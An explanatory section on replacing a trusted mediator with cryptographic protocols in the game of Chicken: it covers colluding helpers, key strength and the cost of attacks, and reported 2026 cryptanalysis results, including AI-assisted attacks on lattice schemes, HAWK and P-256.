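### Helpers who change sides

In bridge, the four players form two partnerships. If partners tell each other everything they know during the deal, there are effectively only two players, and Bárány and Füredi's proof that two players cannot deal fairly applies. Similarly, Ann and Max are useless if Ann reports everything to player 2 and Max reports everything to player 1.

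One disloyal helper can break the protocol with Ann and Max. If Ann tells player 1 the order before player 1 names a position, player 1 gets 5 instead of 10/3. Player 1 could therefore offer her any amount below 5/3 points and still gain. Ann has no payoff of her own in Chicken, so the game gives her no reason to refuse.

More helpers make bribery harder. If the players use secret sharing and have a broadcast channel, the protocol stays secure as long as fewer than half the participants collude. With three helpers there are five participants, so a player must bribe two helpers to break it. Five helpers protect against two bribes. Without a broadcast channel, the players need five helpers to withstand one bribe and eight to withstand two.

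These counts help only if the helpers are independent. Abraham and colleagues mention that one participant might hijack several computers in a network, threaten other participants, or promise them payments. Geffner and Halpern add that one person can hold several identities on a blockchain. An unbounded player may find hijacking especially easy, because it could forge the digital signatures that computers check before accepting software updates. It could then read every share a hijacked computer held, even if the computer's owner remained honest.

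Abraham and colleagues also consider the objection that the players could hire a trusted auditor as their mediator. They reply that groups on the internet change constantly and may not have time to find an auditor they all trust. Helpers also need less trust than an auditor, who would know both players' advice and could sell it alone. A helper holds only one share, which is worthless to a buyer unless enough other helpers sell theirs too.

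## How realistic is an AI party that can break what the other relies on?

No real player has unlimited computing power, but an AI party can do everything an unbounded Chooser does in Chicken if it can break one particular key before it has to move, and for less than it gains. Events in late 2026 suggest that one widely used type of key is much weaker than cryptographers believed, though breaking it still seems to cost millions of dollars. Most of the other codes that could replace a mediator appear unbroken.

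### What "unbounded" idealizes

The definitions of bounded and unbounded players describe only what happens as keys grow, not how long a key must be. Cryptographers consider ElGamal secure in this sense, but anyone can break the small example with p = 23 by hand.

Real players have fixed budgets and key lengths, so engineers measure security in bits. A key has x bits of security if the best known attack takes as much computation as breaking AES, the standard cipher for data, with an x-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work. According to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), breaking 128 bits by brute force would take enough energy to boil all the water on earth. Breaking 85 bits would take only enough to boil a lake, and that energy might cost about $100 million. Cook's rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion.

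Whether an attack is worth its cost depends on the stakes. In Chicken, a Chooser that picks its favourite pair gets 5 points instead of 10/3, a gain of 5/3. An attack that costs $100 million is therefore worthwhile only if a point is worth more than $60 million. If a point is worth $1, 60 bits of security are enough, because on the same scale the attack would cost about $3 and gain $1.67.

### How long the advice has to stay secret

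Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Decrypting a mediator's advice later is useless in a single game, because the advice stops mattering once both players have moved. To pick the pair, a Chooser must break the key before it answers the Preparer's first message. If it only wants to read the Preparer's advice, it has until its own move.

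The players can keep this period short, because an honest run of the protocol for Chicken takes seconds at most. They can start it one minute before they have to move, use a new key, and treat a late answer as a refusal to continue, which the Preparer punishes by daring.

A deadline of one minute makes an expensive attack much harder. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $100 million buys a billion kilowatt-hours. Spread over a year, that is 114 megawatts, which a large data centre can use. To use the same energy in one minute, the attacker would need 60 terawatts, more than fifteen times the average output of all the world's power stations. Even at Cook's lowest estimate, the attacker would need 6 terawatts. A key that a rich opponent can break within a year can therefore still protect a single game.

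The players lose this protection if they reuse the key. Suppose they play once a day for a year and a break takes 30 days. With one key for the whole year, the Chooser can control the last 335 games and gain about 558 points from a single attack. With a new key every day, each break finishes a month too late to affect the game. The Chooser learns only what advice the Preparer received in that game, and so whether the Preparer obeyed it.

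A new key may not be enough if the attacker can do most of the computation in advance. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) raises this possibility for P-256, a standard elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. Players can run ElGamal with points on an elliptic curve instead of numbers modulo p, which makes the keys much shorter. Everyone who uses P-256 uses the same curve, so an attacker who could build one huge table for it might then break individual keys quickly. In the original ElGamal, the Preparer can choose a new prime p for every game, and a table for one prime doesn't help with another.

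Some secrets also have to be kept after the game ends. If a mediator runs an auction, rivals may still want to know a losing bid years later. Similarly, the keys that chip makers use to sign the attestations that authenticate enclaves remain in use for years. An attacker can spend a long time breaking such a key and then use it in a game that lasts a minute.

### An attack that matters in theory

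A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some codes rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in it, and learning with errors is one such problem. Structured lattices contain repeating patterns that make the codes faster and the keys shorter, while unstructured lattices give up that efficiency to leave an attacker less to exploit.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, puts its running time, apart from smaller factors, at

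n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the size of each structured block and k, in this formula, is the number of blocks. If k stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ at n = 256 to 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1024, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

The attack is far slower than this example. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both standards keep n at 256 and use a larger k for more security. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, points out that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of k, so the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve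 the dependence on k.

Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice codes with an ordinary computer, or unstructured lattices even with a quantum one. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

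The result still weakens the argument for structured lattices in the long run. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) says cryptographers should reassess the standards' key strengths. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

Doubts about such lattices predate these results. Cryptographers had defended the security of one structured version of learning with errors with a proof that breaking it would also solve hard problems on "ideal" lattices. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would still rely on those problems being hard. If they are easy, the proof is still correct but gives no assurance that this version is secure.

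### Attacks that matter in practice

An attack can also make some keys recoverable in practice without running in polynomial time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The attack still takes exponential time, and breaking the larger versions remains infeasible. No production system was affected.

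On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum codes immediately. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies supported the faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

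Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

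The most likely target is 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers this from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which includes P-256 and its main alternative but not the larger curve P-384 or RSA, an encryption scheme based on factoring. Valsorda also concludes that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be a significant threat without much better quantum machines.

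The list alone is weak evidence. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the same choices would probably have appeared without a new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an omitted algorithm is not necessarily insecure.

Google's response is harder to explain unless P-256 has a specific problem. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites, and it encourages websites to replace their own P-256 keys too. int08h quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying he heard from a source that P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected.

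Nobody has published the attack. Cook reports a rumour that an N-bit elliptic-curve key now has N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. That would reduce P-256 from 128 bits of security to 85 and cut the computation needed to break it by a factor of trillions. The attack would still take exponential time, and a 384-bit key would restore the 128 bits.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and told people to assume that it affected RSA too, according to Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. But the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange if it knew of a practical attack. Prince may have been thinking of future quantum computers, which also threaten RSA.

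### Which replacements for the mediator are affected

| What the players use | Effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|
| ElGamal on a 256-bit elliptic curve | Probably much weaker; a longer curve may restore its strength |
| ElGamal modulo a large prime | No new attack published; the NSA lists only outdated groups |
| Goldwasser–Micali encryption, based on factoring | No new attack published |
| Oblivious transfer from structured lattices | Better quantum attack in theory, but not in practice |
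| Oblivious transfer from ordinary learning with errors | Stronger theoretical support against quantum attacks |
| Coin toss with a commitment based on AES | Improved attack only on a shortened version of AES |
| Envelopes, one-time tokens, or helpers with physically private lines | None |

A large quantum computer would change the first three rows. It could break ElGamal and Goldwasser–Micali with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires. A Chooser with such a computer could therefore read the list in the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, whichever of these schemes the Preparer used.

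Replacing ElGamal with a post-quantum standard isn't straightforward. The Chooser must be able to refresh a ciphertext, but ML-KEM is designed so that an altered ciphertext no longer gives the right key. A simpler scheme based on learning with errors allows refreshing, but it takes care because each ciphertext contains a small random error, and the Preparer can compute the total error when it decrypts. If the original error was 3 and the Chooser added another small one, the total could reveal which position the Chooser picked.

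The Chooser can hide the original error by adding a much larger one. If it draws the new error at random from a range of 2⁶⁰ numbers, an original error of 3 produces almost exactly the same totals as one of −4. Even an unbounded Preparer then learns practically nothing, but the ciphertexts must be longer. The players can also avoid refreshing by using the general protocols for secure computation that rely on learning with errors.

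CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. In the mediator protocol, the Preparer can do this by splitting each action between two codes. This helps less against an AI developer whose model can find attacks on both codes.

### An attack that only one player knows

Two players with identical computers can have very different abilities if only one knows a fast algorithm. Such differences occur in practice. For example, Anthropic showed its lattice results to several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The discovery behind the NSA's warning is still secret, and Britain learned of it through classified channels.

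One AI company has tried to avoid finding such attacks. *The Information*, quoted by int08h, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. His warning covered factoring, discrete logarithms (the problem behind ElGamal) and lattice problems, and also applied to models available only inside the company.

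An attack can also stay secret for a long time. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves when it left P-256 off its list of approved algorithms in 2015. Everything on that list seems to have survived the newly discovered attack. The theory is speculative, and the NSA would have produced the same list if it had simply preferred longer keys.

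Secret knowledge is harder to detect than hardware. A data centre that uses 114 megawatts is hard to hide, and its size limits how many keys its owner can try, but an algorithm that breaks the code may fit on a few pages. Inspecting a player's machines therefore can't show that the player is too weak to break a code. The Preparer has to include the possibility that the Chooser knows a secret attack in its estimate of p, the probability that the Chooser can read the list. If one player is much more likely to know such attacks, that player should prepare the list.

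Publishing an attack removes the inequality, because both players then know which codes to avoid and can switch to others before they play. The weaker player is most exposed between the attack's discovery and the switch.

A player with a secret attack also has a reason not to use it in a low-stakes game. If it wins suspiciously often, its opponents may change codes, and the attack would then lose its value everywhere else. The Preparer's risk of being attacked in such a game can therefore be much smaller than the probability that the Chooser knows an attack.

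### Games in which computation has a price

In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model players who each choose a program to play the game, and whose payoffs depend on both the outcome and the cost of running the program. The cost can reflect running time, memory, or the use of random numbers. The model includes unbounded players, who compute for free, and bounded players, who compute for free up to a limit they cannot exceed, but it also allows players who are neither.

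Suppose the Chooser loses c points by breaking the Preparer's key. In Chicken, it will break the key to pick its favourite pair only if c is less than 5/3. If it can finish only after answering the Preparer, it can still read the advice, but that is worthwhile only if c is less than 1/3. The Preparer's risk p is then the probability that the Chooser can break the key and gain more than c from doing so, which means p depends on the stakes.

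For example, suppose the Preparer thinks there is a 20% chance that the Chooser knows an attack costing $100 million. If a point is worth $1 million, the attack would gain the Chooser less than $2 million, so the Chooser will not use it and the Preparer can safely run the protocol. If a point is worth $100 million, the attack would gain the Chooser $167 million, more than it costs. The 20% chance is then above the limit of 1/7, so the Preparer should insist on a fair lottery.

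Reducing players' payoffs for the computation they use can also remove equilibria. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors as an example. If choosing a move at random reduces a player's payoff more than playing a fixed move does, each player prefers a fixed move that does at least as well as randomizing against the other's strategy. But for any pair of fixed moves, at least one player would gain by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

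The encryption protocol has the same problem on a small scale. If the Chooser picks a position at random, the Preparer gains nothing by shuffling the list and can save the effort. But if the Preparer never shuffles, the Chooser can always pick the position of (C,D). If the Preparer does shuffle, the Chooser can save effort by always picking the first position, and the Preparer would then put (D,C) there. Generating a few random digits takes almost no computation, so running the protocol honestly is still very close to an equilibrium.

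Halpern and Pass also connect their model to secure computation by defining a test for whether a protocol can replace a mediator. Roughly, a protocol passes if, in every game of a certain class and under every rule they allow for how computation lowers payoffs, players willing to use the mediator honestly are also willing to run the protocol. They prove that passing this test is equivalent to a version of cryptographic security.

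This version has to be stricter than ordinary definitions, which require only that anything a cheating player can achieve in the protocol, it could also achieve with the mediator, possibly with much more computation. The extra computation matters when players lose points for computing. Suppose a trick gains 5/3 points, but the computation it needs loses the player 1 point in the protocol and 100 points with the mediator. The player would be honest with the mediator and cheat in the protocol. Halpern and Pass therefore require the two deductions to be close in every run.

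Their model penalizes players for running a program but not for finding it, and the two can take very different amounts of work. The improved attack on HAWK took Claude Mythos Preview about 60 hours to develop and verify, and whoever has it can use it against any number of HAWK-256 keys. To describe a game in which only one player knows such an attack, the model would have to give the players different sets of programs and leave the other player unsure which set its opponent has.
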